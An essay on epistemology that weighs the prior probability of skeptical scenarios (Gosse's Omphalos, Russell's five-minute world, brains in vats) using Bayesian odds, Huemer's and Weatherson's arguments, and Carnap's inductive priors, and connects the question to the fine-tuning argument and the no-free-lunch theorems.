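# How much prior probability skeptical scenarios deserve, and what the answer does to the fine-tuning argument

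## Skeptical scenarios and prior probabilities

A skeptical scenario fits all of your evidence, but in it much of what you believe is false. You might be a brain in a vat, fed experiences by a computer. Or the world might have begun last Thursday, with its fossils, archives and memories already in place. Philosophers have traditionally asked whether anyone can know that such scenarios are false, but one can also ask how probable they are and what justifies that probability. Because a skeptical scenario fits everything you have observed, the answer depends on how probable it was before you made those observations.

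### A world with a false past

In 1857 the English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse, in *Omphalos* (Greek for "navel"), tried to reconcile geology with the Bible. Geologists had concluded that the earth was immensely old, but according to a literal reading of Genesis, God made it in six days. Gosse observed that living things develop in cycles. A cow was once a calf, the calf was an embryo, and the embryo came from an ovum in the body of another cow, with no natural first stage. He reasoned that if God created the first cow, he had to start the cycle at some stage, and at any stage the animal would bear the marks of earlier stages that never happened. Gosse called these unreal stages *prochronic* and the ones that took place in real time *diachronic*. He held that no observation can tell them apart.

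Gosse asks the reader to imagine looking at a newly created tree-fern with a botanist who doesn't know it is new. The botanist counts about 150 scars left by old fronds, a dozen living fronds and a dozen withered ones. Assuming that the plant grows six fronds a year, he concludes that it is at least thirty years old. His reasoning is faultless, but his conclusion is false because the fern was created less than five minutes ago.

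Gosse then extended his argument from ferns to the whole earth. If every newly created organism had to carry traces of a past it never had, then rocks and their fossils might carry such traces too, though he offered this only as a possibility. If God had created the world in 1857, it would have contained half-built houses, ruined castles, worn clothes in wardrobes and corpses at every stage of decay. Gosse saw no problem in starlight from very distant stars either, since God could have created the light wave at the observer's eye, making the rest of its journey prochronic, or part of a past that never happened.

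The obvious complaint was that this makes God a liar. Gosse's friend Charles Kingsley, a clergyman and novelist, made it in a letter refusing to review the book. Gosse had already argued in print that a grown tree without rings would not be that kind of tree, so the rings come with the tree and nobody put them there to mislead. This is a fair reply about tree rings but a weaker one about fossils, since a cliff without fossils is still a cliff. To extend the reply to fossils, Gosse had to suppose that the globe has a life cycle, as a cow does, and he admitted that he could not show this.

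Gosse wanted the argument to disqualify geology on the question of dates. Geologists could keep all their findings except the actual chronology, and the six days of Genesis would stand unopposed. But the argument applies to more than geology. If God could have started the world in 1857 with everything in it, that would include the Bibles and everyone's memories of having read them.

Bertrand Russell took the idea to that extreme in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), in a lecture on memory. He remarked that logic does not rule out a world that came into existence five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" things that never happened. His reason was that a memory is an event happening now, and no event at one time logically requires an event at another. So nothing that happens now or later could refute the hypothesis. Russell thought it tenable but uninteresting, and did not try to persuade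 anyone of it. He used it to isolate what happens when we remember: we have present images, with feelings of familiarity and pastness, and a belief about what they refer to. He assumed that we do know things about the past, but conceded that it is hard to find any ground except a practical one for thinking that memory is not a delusion.

Gosse made a claim about what God did and gave a reason for it, whereas Russell described a bare possibility, with no creator and no reason why the world should have begun five minutes ago. The difference matters when assigning probabilities, because a hypothesis can be impossible to refute and still be extremely improbable. Russell's scenario is the purest case of what we will call the recent-creation hypothesis, the claim that the world began a short time ago with all its records and memories of an earlier past. Its rival, the ordinary hypothesis, is the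 claim that the world is roughly as it appears, with a real past and a regular future.

### Broken patterns and deceptive experience

In a pattern-breaking scenario, your senses work, your memories are accurate and every record is genuine, but a pattern you have observed fails to continue. If everything in the universe turns to jam tomorrow, for example, your only mistake is to extend a pattern from the part of the world you have observed to the part you have not. This is the problem of induction, which David Hume made famous in the eighteenth century. In a deception scenario, such as being a brain in a vat or living in Russell's five-minute world, your experience or memory is itself misleading. Another example, from physics, is the Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by chance fluctuation, with memories of a past it never had.

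Waiting can refute only one of the two sorts. The jam hypothesis will fail tomorrow, though a skeptic can always move the date to the day after, whereas you will never find out that you are not a brain in a vat, however long you wait.

They also differ in whether a broader view of evidence could help rule them out. Some philosophers hold that your evidence consists of facts about the world, such as that you have hands, and not merely of how things seem to you. In the discussion under the blog post *Skepticism and Wacky Priors* (2008), Richard Chappell points out that someone with this view could use the fact of having hands to rule out being a brain in a vat. This doesn't work against the jam scenario, because tomorrow's events are not part of anyone's evidence today, however broadly evidence is defined.

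The two doubts also reinforce each other. In *A New Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Colin McGinn considers bread that fails to nourish anyone tomorrow. This would break a pattern in nature only if bread really nourished people in the past, and we might only seem to remember that it did. Without an answer to skepticism about the past, we could not even establish that nature had become irregular.

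The five-minute world resembles the jam world in that both have a boundary in time that isn't needed to explain anything in your experience. In the jam world the ordinary course of nature stops at some moment in the future, and in the five-minute world it starts in the recent past.

### Credences and possible worlds

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads is as confident of heads as of tails. In the standard picture, credences attach to hypotheses, and a hypothesis is a set of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way everything could be, past and future. The hypothesis that it will rain in Lima tomorrow is the set of all worlds in which it does, and your credence in rain is the total credence you give to those worlds.

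Your prior for a hypothesis is your credence in it before you consider the evidence under discussion. In daily life, a prior usually rests on older evidence, as when a doctor's prior that a patient has flu, before any test, depends on how common flu is that month. Skeptical scenarios fit all the older evidence, so it can't set their priors. The prior that matters is the one you would start with if you had no evidence at all.

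Chappell describes learning as a process of elimination. You start with a credence in each possible world. New evidence rules out the worlds that conflict with it, and you divide their credence among the remaining worlds in proportion to the credence each already had. He takes three hypotheses: that the sun exploded in 1999, that history went as it actually did but the sun will not rise tomorrow, and that history went as it actually did and the sun will rise. Suppose, for illustration, that their credences are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Actual history rules out the explosion, and its 0.5 is divided between the other two in the ratio 1 to 4, which raises them to 0.2 and 0.8. Sunrise remains four times as probable as no sunrise.

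Anyone who started with the opposite ratio would reach the opposite conclusion. Chappell's example is the "counter-inductivist", whose priors make a long run of sunrises strong evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow. This person handles the evidence correctly, so if we think they are unreasonable, we have to fault their priors.

A commenter objected that nobody can be certain of actual history from their senses and memory. Chappell agreed, but replied that this does not affect the comparison between sunrise and no sunrise. It does matter for the recent-creation hypothesis, which your evidence rules out if it is that the past took place, but not if it is only that you seem to remember a past.

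Possible worlds don't capture uncertainty about who you are or what time it is. If you wake in a dark hotel room with no clock, you could know every fact about the history of the world and still not know whether it is two in the morning or five. Philosophers represent this uncertainty with centered worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked person and time. Chappell notes that his method extends to them. Imagine two equally probable universes of a hundred people each, where ninety people see a red sky in the first and ten do in the second. If you look up and see red, you can rule out ten of the hundred positions you might occupy in the first universe and ninety in the second, so the first is now nine times as probable as the second. This calculation assumes that, within each universe, you were equally likely to be any of the hundred people. That assumption is harmless here but becomes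 contentious when most of the people are victims of an illusion.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Evidence seldom eliminates a hypothesis outright. More often it is likelier on one hypothesis than on another, and Bayes' rule handles such cases. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Write P(H) for the prior of a hypothesis H, P(E | H) for its likelihood given evidence E, and P(H | E) for its posterior, the credence it should have once you have learned E. Then

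P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis there is. It disappears when one compares two hypotheses, because it divides both sides equally:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The evidence enters only through the likelihood ratio.

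*The Fine-Tuning Argument*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, gives this example. An opaque jar holds either 10 or 1,000 ping-pong balls, numbered in sequence, and you think the two equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Someone draws a ball at random and it is number 3. The chance of drawing number 3 is 1/10 if the jar holds 10 balls and 1/1,000 if it holds 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The posterior odds are therefore 100 to 1 that the jar holds 10 balls, a credence of about 0.99.

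The slides then describe a bet in which you win $50 if the jar is the large one and lose $1 if it is the small one. Before the draw, the bet is worth $24.50 on average, so you should take it. After the draw, you would lose about 50 cents on average, and the prize would have to be $100 for you to break even.

If the jar instead comes from a warehouse that holds a thousand large jars for every small one, the odds that it is small start at 1 to 1,000. Drawing ball number 3 still multiplies those odds by 100, so they end at 1 to 10, and you should be fairly confident that the jar is large. This conclusion depends on the proportion of large jars in the warehouse, which you can't learn by examining the ball. If the balls have no numbers, every draw yields a blank ball whichever jar it is, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Even a million draws, with each ball put back, would leave you with the odds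 you started with.

A skeptical scenario and its ordinary rival make all your evidence equally probable, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. The same is true of two hypotheses that both entail the actual history of the world so far but disagree about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Two open questions

Chappell hopes that general principles such as coherence, systematic unity and simplicity will favor some priors over others, and so help explain what prior a skeptical scenario should get. If they do not, it is a brute fact which priors are rational, and a lucky coincidence that we have them. The economist Robin Hanson has pressed the worry about luck, arguing that you seem to have no basis for trusting your priors over other people's unless you have grounds for thinking that whatever gave you yours tracks the truth better than whatever gave them theirs. Chappell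 replies with a case in which someone flips a coin and will secretly scramble your reasoning if it lands heads. It lands tails, and you wake up believing as usual that 2 + 2 = 4. You were lucky, but that gives you no reason to doubt your arithmetic.

He is right that luck alone does not undermine a belief. But you have excellent reasons to believe that 2 + 2 = 4 apart from the coin, and so far we have no such reasons for giving the five-minute world a low prior.

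The other question concerns the fine-tuning argument for the existence of God, which runs as follows. Life could exist only because the constants of physics, such as the strength of gravity, fell within narrow ranges. Such values would be very improbable if there is one universe and nothing aimed its constants at life (the chance hypothesis). But it is not improbable that God would design a universe with them, a premise that Donahue identifies as crucial in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* (2024). So the constants are evidence that an agent chose them so that life would exist (the design hypothesis).

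This has the form of the jar example, with a large likelihood ratio and prior odds that still need a value. In August 2026, while Chappell and the blogger Matthew Adelstein were debating the existence of God, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* that those prior odds should be very low. He says that a powerful hidden being who wanted exactly this outcome would explain anything. Aliens who wanted Napoleon to win, for example, would explain his victories against larger armies. Such explanations fit the facts better than true ones do, so anyone who wants to reject them has to give them a low probability before weighing the evidence. The same objection applies to Gosse's creator, who made the rocks with exactly the fossils we find in them.

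Adelstein thinks that God escapes the penalty, because a mind without limits is simpler than a designer with a particular set of powers and desires. The chance hypothesis has its own difficulty, since calling the life-permitting values improbable requires a prior distribution over the values the constants could have taken. Whatever principle makes the five-minute world improbable may also constrain the choice of distribution, which could either strengthen or weaken the fine-tuning argument.

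## Finding out how much the evidence can decide

Evidence refutes many strange hypotheses, and we don't need to argue about the priors of those. Of Chappell's three hypotheses, actual history rules out only the one in which the sun exploded in 1999. Learning more about the past wouldn't help rule out the other two, because both include whatever happened in the past.

Even the hypothesis that the sun exploded in 1999 is harder to refute than it seems. Your memories and records seem to describe the years since then, but you could have the same ones if the sun did explode and a computer in another solar system is feeding them to your brain. Your evidence rules out the explosion worlds in which nobody is left to remember anything. To dismiss the others, you must already think that such deceptions are improbable.

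### A world that begins with 1,000 bits of records

Suppose your records of the past, including your memories, answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each answer is one bit. The questions are logically independent, so any combination of answers is possible. That makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible sets of records, and you have one of them.

An ordinary history wouldn't make all these sets equally probable, because its records tend to agree. If you remember a wedding, there is probably a certificate, and a cousin who remembers it too. Suppose that an ordinary history leaves 100 of the answers to chance, each as likely to be yes as no, and that those 100 determine the other 900. If your records agree in this way, their likelihood on the ordinary hypothesis is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

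Suppose instead that the world began five minutes ago with random records, as if someone had flipped a fair coin for each of the 1,000 answers. The likelihood is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is smaller by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷¹. Someone who initially thought random creation a trillion times as probable as an ordinary history would end up practically certain that it was false.

A skeptic can respond by writing the records into the hypothesis: the world began five minutes ago with exactly these records, followed by the full list of 1,000 answers. This hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, higher than that of the ordinary hypothesis. But it is only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally probable ways for random creation to turn out, so its prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the prior of random creation. The lower prior exactly cancels the gain in likelihood, because the longer hypothesis describes the same possible worlds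 as those where random creation happened to yield your records.

The skeptic does better by proposing that the world began five minutes ago with whatever records an ordinary history would have produced by then. This hypothesis leaves the same 100 answers to chance as the ordinary one, and the other 900 follow from them, so both have a likelihood of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio is 1, and only the priors can favor one over the other.

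In the table, *h*, *r* and *c* stand for the priors of an ordinary history, random creation and copying. The posterior odds between any two hypotheses are the ratio of their entries in the last column.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary history | *h* | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | *h* × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Recent creation, random records | *r* | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | *r* × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Recent creation, exactly these records | *r* × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 | *r* × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
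| Recent creation, copied records | *c* | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | *c* × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Building the evidence into a hypothesis moves the cost from the likelihood to the prior. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, compares it to pushing a bump around under a rug. The general proof is short. Suppose that a hypothesis B makes the evidence E improbable, and someone adds an assumption A, chosen so that B and A together entail E. Every world in which B and A are both true is then a world in which B and E are both true, so

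P(B and A) ≤ P(B and E) = P(B) × P(E | B).

The right-hand side is B's prior times its likelihood. Adding A to B can lower this product but never raise it. The same is true of the ordinary hypothesis. A version of it that listed all 1,000 answers would have a likelihood of 1 but a prior of only *h* × 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Copying carries a penalty too, since a world could begin in many ways that don't imitate an ordinary history. But this penalty doesn't depend on the content or number of your records. With a million bits instead of 1,000, random creation would do far worse against the ordinary hypothesis, while copying would do exactly as well as before. So you can't find out how large *c* is by collecting more records.

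Your records favor an ordinary history over random creation by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰, but they favor copying over random creation by the same factor. According to a review of Tomoji Shogenji's book *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher thinks the problem of skepticism arises because rival hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, even though we have plenty of evidence that raises the probability of the natural world.

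### Huemer's argument against the brain in a vat

Huemer thinks that likelihoods seriously weaken the case for skepticism. Skeptics usually claim that the vat hypothesis predicts your experiences, so no experience can count against it. Huemer replies that what he calls the broad hypothesis does not predict them, because it specifies only that scientists with a computer are stimulating your brain to have some experiences or other.

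To show why, Huemer used a program that fills a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colors to generate 200 images. They all looked like the same static, and showing them at ten a second revealed no pattern. He is sure that you could watch such a program for the rest of your life and never see anything else. Almost every sequence of experiences that a computer could feed to a brain would be just as meaningless, so if all the sequences are equally probable, the chance of a coherent one is practically zero, as in the random-records case.

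A skeptic can object that scientists have goals and don't choose experiences at random, so they would give a brain a coherent life if they wanted to. Huemer agrees that considering their goals is the better way to estimate the likelihood. But they might want the brain to feel pleasure, see purple, or live through something funny or morally improving, and a bland life in the early twenty-first century seems an odd choice by comparison. Their equipment would also have to run without failures or noticeable delays, and their programmers would have to write an enormous program without any bugs you would notice. Huemer concludes that a brain in a vat would almost certainly not have experiences like ours.

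The ordinary hypothesis seems open to the same complaint, because reliable perception doesn't predict your particular experiences either. Someone who perceives the world reliably might live on Mars or be an octopus. Huemer grants this and says his argument concerns only broad features of experience, such as that we seem to see lasting objects and never see glitches. In terms of the 1,000 bits, no broad hypothesis predicts the 100 answers that an ordinary history leaves to chance, but the ordinary hypothesis predicts that the other 900 will agree with them.

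A better objection, which Huemer also accepts, is that reliable perception doesn't guarantee coherent experience, because the world itself might be a chaos of properties scattered at random through space and time. To predict coherence, the ordinary hypothesis has to include lasting objects that obey laws. This addition lowers its prior, but Huemer points out that the vat hypothesis needs it too, since brains, vats and computers are lasting objects. The two reductions in prior probability then cancel. They would not obviously cancel if the rival hypothesis were another scenario Huemer mentions, in which a deceiving God plants images in a mind and there are no physical objects. They do roughly cancel for the five-minute world, which has had objects and laws for as long as it has existed.

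The harder test is a vat hypothesis of the copying kind, in which the scientists set out to make a perfect simulation of ordinary life and succeed. Its likelihood is as high as that of the ordinary hypothesis, so Huemer has to look to the prior:

P(perfect simulation) = P(vat) × P(perfect simulation | vat)

His earlier reasons for thinking that scientists with a vat would seldom produce a life like yours are now reasons for thinking that the last term is small, so the argument about likelihoods has in effect become an argument about priors. Huemer makes this point in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, where he argues that the perfect simulation and the real world have the same empirical predictions. Our reason for rejecting the simulation, he concludes, must be *a priori*, meaning that it doesn't come from experience. He also argues that we couldn't learn from experience that such deceptions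 are rare, because any inference from experience relies on priors. Besides, a good enough simulation would include the experiences that seemed to teach us this.

The argument about priors rests on two judgments. The first is that the broad vat hypothesis isn't much more probable at the start than the ordinary one. Huemer defends this by saying that the two are about equally simple and general, and that the ordinary hypothesis is, if anything, more intuitive. The second is that perfect simulations make up a tiny share of the possible vats. Huemer wrote in his textbook *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* that adding assumptions to the vat hypothesis brings "no free lunch". In an online book club about the textbook, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that this makes the prior lower, but asked why it should be low. He noted that people in fiction mostly use vats to simulate reality, so Huemer's argument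 must depend on giving the real world a high prior. In the last round, Huemer replied that writers choose perfect simulations because they make good stories, which doesn't make them likely.

Huemer is right about fiction, but Caplan's question still matters, because the size of the penalty depends a lot on what you count. If you count sequences of experience, the share that resembles ordinary life is as negligible as 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. Huemer prefers to count the goals and abilities that scientists might have. With that method, the share might be one in a million or one in a thousand, and he declines to estimate it. A penalty of one in a thousand is enough to justify preferring the real world, but a careful person might still worry about the vat.

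Russell's five-minute world has no scientists whose goals could be counted. One could instead count the possible ways for a world to begin, and those that look like the middle of an ordinary history would be about as rare as recognizable pictures among Huemer's random images. But the copying hypothesis specifies a rule for how the world began, not a particular beginning, and Huemer's argument includes no method for counting rules.

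Huemer says he would take seriously a theory that could explain only experiences like ours, as people eventually took Copernicus seriously, but he would call it a new theory of nature rather than a skeptical scenario. Copernicus's theory could explain why planets sometimes appear to move backward, and if they had never done so, astronomers would have had a reason to reject it. The copying hypothesis looks similar because it also predicts only one kind of experience, but a world able to begin fully formed could have begun with any records, so the skeptic has to add the restriction to ordinary-looking ones.

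### Counting external facts as evidence

Brian Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, proves a theorem about the limits of evidence. Let E be your evidence about past winters in Ithaca, New York, and let H be the claim that it will snow there next winter. The statement "either E is false or H is true" amounts to saying that E isn't misleading you about the snow. The theorem shows that learning E makes this statement less probable, unless it was already certain, because learning E removes only worlds where E is false, and the statement is true in all of them.

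Suppose that your credence is 0.5 that E is false, 0.45 that E is true and it will snow, and 0.05 that E is true and it won't. The statement that E is false or it will snow then has a probability of 0.95. Learning E rules out the first possibility, so the probability of the statement falls to 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Your credence in snow may rise at the same time, for example from 0.7 to 0.9 if you thought snow was 50% likely given that E is false. So the evidence can make you more confident of snow, but it can't be what convinced you that the evidence isn't misleading.

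Weatherson sees two ways to respond without becoming a skeptic. You can accept that you know, before any evidence, that you aren't being misled, even though you might have been, or you can deny that rational people always respond to evidence by ruling out possible worlds and rescaling their credences in the rest. He suspects the second is better, because sometimes you can't see what evidence supports until you have it. If he is right, your starting credences don't settle everything in advance. But you would still have to explain why records of snowy winters support another snowy winter rather than a sunny one, which is much the same question as the one about priors.

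A more popular response is to claim that we have more evidence than the skeptic allows. Nicholas Silins (2005), in *Deception and Evidence*, describes two men, Gary and Barry, who have all the same beliefs and apparent experiences. Gary lives in the ordinary world, and when he seems to see two bananas in a bowl, there usually are two. Barry is a brain in a vat. Evidence externalism is the view that people like Gary and Barry can have different evidence. Its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, holds that your evidence is whatever you know, so Gary's evidence includes the fact that he sees bananas, and Barry's does not. Since a brain in a vat doesn't see real bananas, the vat hypothesis has a likelihood of 0 on Gary's evidence, and its prior no longer matters.

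This works less well against recent creation. If the world began five minutes ago, the fossils in it are still real stones, and you really see them. So facts about the objects around you don't favor either a five-minute past or a long one. To rule out the five-minute world, an externalist has to say that your evidence also includes facts about the past, such as what you ate for breakfast, and that these facts are part of your evidence because you remember them.

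Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, finds the view implausible even for perception. Suppose he rolls two dice out of your sight, and puts a wax apple on his desk if both land on six and a real apple otherwise. The dice land on three and four, so you are looking at a real apple. If your evidence is that the apple is real, you can work out just by looking at it that the dice didn't both land on six. Surely you can't, because the two apples look the same, so the chance of a wax one should still be 1 in 36 after you look.

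An externalist might answer that this case is special because the dice could easily have landed on six. Schwarz therefore changes the case so that he uses the wax apple only if the third and fourth decimal digits of the gravitational constant, which you don't know, are both nine. They are four and three, and nothing like the roll of a die could have made them different. Yet it is just as absurd that you could learn about the gravitational constant by looking at an apple.

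Silins argues that externalism gives no advantage over the skeptic, though he doesn't reject it outright. If Barry is justified in believing that he isn't a brain in a vat, something other than Gary's extra evidence must justify him, and it will justify Gary too, so Gary doesn't need the extra evidence. If Barry isn't justified, the externalist has to explain why two people to whom everything seems exactly the same can differ in whether they are justified at all. Silins also makes a more general argument against externalism. Jeffrey Dunn replied in *Evidential externalism* (2012) that the consequence Silins dislikes is not so unattractive, and that a similar argument threatens the opposite view. Even if Dunn is right, externalists would still have to deal with induction.

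Chappell called it a "non-starter" there, because nobody's evidence today includes whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Weatherson's *Scepticism, Rationalism and Externalism* (2005) has a parallel case, Winter Wonderland, a world with our history and usually our weather, but where every day in Ithaca next winter is sunny. Weatherson adds that the difficulty isn't limited to the future. If your evidence consists of the objects you perceive, you know about those objects but very little else. You wouldn't know, for example, that it isn't snowing in Sydney right now.

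Williamson's version could avoid this if your evidence included everything you know, even about the future. Weatherson (2014) says this stretches the concept of evidence to breaking point. Chappell wondered whether an externalist might appeal instead to our knowledge of what causes things. If your evidence included the fact that the earth will keep turning, it would rule out a day without a sunrise. But everything anyone has observed about the earth's rotation fits both a law that holds forever and one that lapses tonight, so you could know which is true only if you could already rely on induction.

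Schwarz concludes that everyone needs a prior that favors some worlds over others that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose you have seen 112 ravens, all of them black. You should think the next one will probably be black, although your evidence doesn't entail it. The rules of probability then require that, before you saw any ravens, you gave more credence to 112 black ravens followed by another black one than to 112 black ravens followed by one of a different color. The philosopher Nilanjan Das has objected to relying on an *a priori* bias against skeptical scenarios, but Schwarz replies that nobody could learn from experience without a bias of this kind. If we need such a bias in the raven case, we might as well use it in the apple case too.

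Skeptics can still refuse to adopt it. In *Skepticism, Rationality and Default Trust* (2009), Chappell describes the traditional skeptic as someone who trusts reasoning as much as we do but starts with a prior in which all possible worlds are equally probable.

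## Why possible worlds cannot all be given equal probability

The traditional skeptic's starting point looks fair, because before you have any evidence you have no reason to think one possible world likelier than another. It applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal credence when nothing favors one over another. Huemer (2009) defends the rule in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* by arguing that if you don't have equal reason to believe two alternatives, you must have more reason to believe one of them. So if you have no reason to prefer either, you have equal reason to believe each.

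Giving every possibility equal probability works well in simple cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors. If you know nothing else, your chance of choosing the right door is 1/3. But if you give whole worlds equal probability, you can no longer learn from experience.

### Three objects and eight worlds

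Rudolf Carnap compared two ways of distributing credence over possible worlds in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) and developed the comparison in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). In a universe of three objects, each of which either has some property F or lacks it, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. The first way is to give each world a credence of 1/8. The second is to give equal credence to the four possible totals of Fs (zero, one, two or three) and divide each total's 1/4 equally among the worlds with that total.

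| First, second and third object | Number of Fs | Equal credence in worlds | Equal credence in totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, F, F | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| F, F, not F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| F, not F, F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not F, F, F | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| F, not F, not F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not F, F, not F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not F, not F, F | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| not F, not F, not F | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

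Suppose you examine the first two objects and both are F. Only the first two rows of the table fit what you have seen. If you began with equal credence in worlds, those rows have 1/8 each, so your credence that the third object is F is 1/2, the same as before you looked at anything. If you began with equal credence in totals, the rows have 1/4 and 1/12, odds of 3 to 1, so your credence that the third object is F is 3/4, up from 2/3 after the first F alone.

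If you start with equal credence in every possible world, examining some objects teaches you nothing about the rest. Carnap considers a universe of 101 objects, of which you have examined 100. Whether all of them were F, or fifty, or none, two worlds remain, one where the last object is F and one where it isn't, and you give them equal credence. Adopting this prior, he wrote, amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Huemer compares it to betting on a coin you know to be fair. Fifty heads in a row wouldn't change your expectations for the next toss, because you were already certain that the tosses are independent.

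Giving all possible worlds equal probability prevents you from learning about the past as well as the future. Suppose yesterday was either rainy or dry, and you remember either rain or a dry day. If you give all four combinations equal credence, remembering rain leaves you with a credence of 1/2 that it rained. Under the skeptic's equal prior, all of history is like a series of coin tosses, just as your records were under random creation.

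### The rule of succession

Equal credence in totals leads to a general rule. Suppose you have observed n objects, k of which were F, and one object remains. In one of the two remaining worlds the last object is F, and the total is k + 1. In the other it isn't, and the total is k. Both totals began with the same credence, but each divides it among a different number of worlds. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects out of a, then C(n + 1, k + 1) worlds have the first total and C(n + 1, k) have the second. The odds that the last object is F are therefore

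C(n + 1, k) / C(n + 1, k + 1) = (k + 1) / (n + 1 − k),

which makes the probability

P(next object is F) = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

With two Fs out of two, this is 3/4, as before. Carnap showed that the answer doesn't depend on how many objects you have yet to observe. The formula is called the rule of succession, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it long before Carnap. After Schwarz's 112 black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is 113/114, or a little over 99%.

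As with the ravens, you can expect a third F after two only if you gave F, F, F more credence than F, F, not F from the start. So anyone who learns from experience already gives less credence to worlds in which past patterns stop. For example, if a universe has 100 objects and you give equal credence to each possible number of Fs, from 0 to 100, each number gets 1/101. The world where everything is F is then about 10²⁹ times as probable as any particular world with fifty Fs, because about 10²⁹ worlds have fifty Fs and they split their 1/101 equally.

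### Can indifference choose the right prior?

Carnap chose equal credence in totals for its consequences, including that it allows people to learn. This prior could also be defended as neutral because it treats a set of possibilities alike, but Carnap didn't defend it that way. He thought that the principle of indifference leads to contradictions and "must be abandoned", and that the totals differ too conspicuously in their logical features for the principle to apply to them anyway. The one requirement he thought compelling was that a prior should treat all objects alike, so that swapping two of them makes no difference, and equal credence in worlds also meets that requirement.

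Carnap pointed out that even the rule of succession can't be right for every property. Before any observations, it gives each property a probability of 1/2. If "black and large" and "black and small" each had probability 1/2, an object would be certain to be black, yet the rule also gives "black" 1/2. So the rule can be applied only after deciding which properties are basic.

Carnap later placed his priors on a continuous scale. For a property that things either have or lack, the probability that the next object has it is

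(k + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where the number λ measures how slowly you learn. Setting λ to 2 gives the rule of succession. If λ is 200, two Fs out of two raise the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.505, and as λ grows without limit you approach equal credence in worlds and stop learning altogether. No value of λ stands out as the logically correct one.

All these priors also ignore order, because they treat objects alike. If a hundred days have alternated between F and not F, the rule of succession still gives a probability of 51/102, or 1/2, that tomorrow will be F. Hilary Putnam proved a more general result in 1963, described in Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus's *Inductive Logic* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For any prior of a broad, computable kind that includes the one Carnap chose in 1950, there is a computable pattern that you would never become confident of, however long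 it continued. Ignoring order matters for skeptical scenarios, which often involve a pattern that breaks once. Carnap's prior gives two worlds with the same totals the same credence, even if one changes abruptly on a particular day and the other fluctuates at random.

Huemer tries to defend indifference by specifying which possibilities should get equal credence. Suppose someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, and switches a lamp on only if it is red. Dividing your credence equally between "on" and "off" gives red 1/2, while dividing it equally among the colors gives red 1/3. Huemer says to start with the colors, because the draw explains the state of the lamp. Likewise, if a process yields F with some fixed objective chance, the chance explains the outcomes, so he says to spread your credence evenly over the possible chances from 0 to 1. The probability of n Fs in a row is then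 the average of cⁿ over all chances c, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the probability of n + 1 Fs by that of n Fs gives the probability that the next outcome is F after n Fs in a row. This is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession again.

The chance might not be fixed, but Huemer replies that even a small prior for a fixed chance is enough. Suppose you give a fixed chance a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise expect each outcome to be a fresh coin toss. Twenty Fs in a row have a probability of 1/21 if the chance is fixed and about one in a million if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 50,000, so the odds on a fixed chance rise to about 50 to 1.

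Robert Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* (2017), objects that a sensible skeptic would reject the coin-toss hypothesis and say instead that the chance of F has been fixed until now and will be zero from now on. This hypothesis makes the twenty Fs exactly as probable as an ordinary fixed chance does. If the two start out equally probable, your credence that the next outcome will be F approaches 1/2, however long the run. Smithson adds that if you are indifferent over every way the chance could vary with time, past outcomes are no evidence about the next one. He is right that indifference alone can't justify induction. Huemer's calculation defeats the hypothesis that outcomes are random, as your records defeated random creation, but it doesn't defeat a hypothesis that matches the ordinary one up to the present.

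### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science are a version of this result. They show that any prediction method that does better than chance in some environments does worse than chance in others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) illustrates this with a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. Most people who saw it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11 would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 matches the same three results, and it turns 0 into 9.

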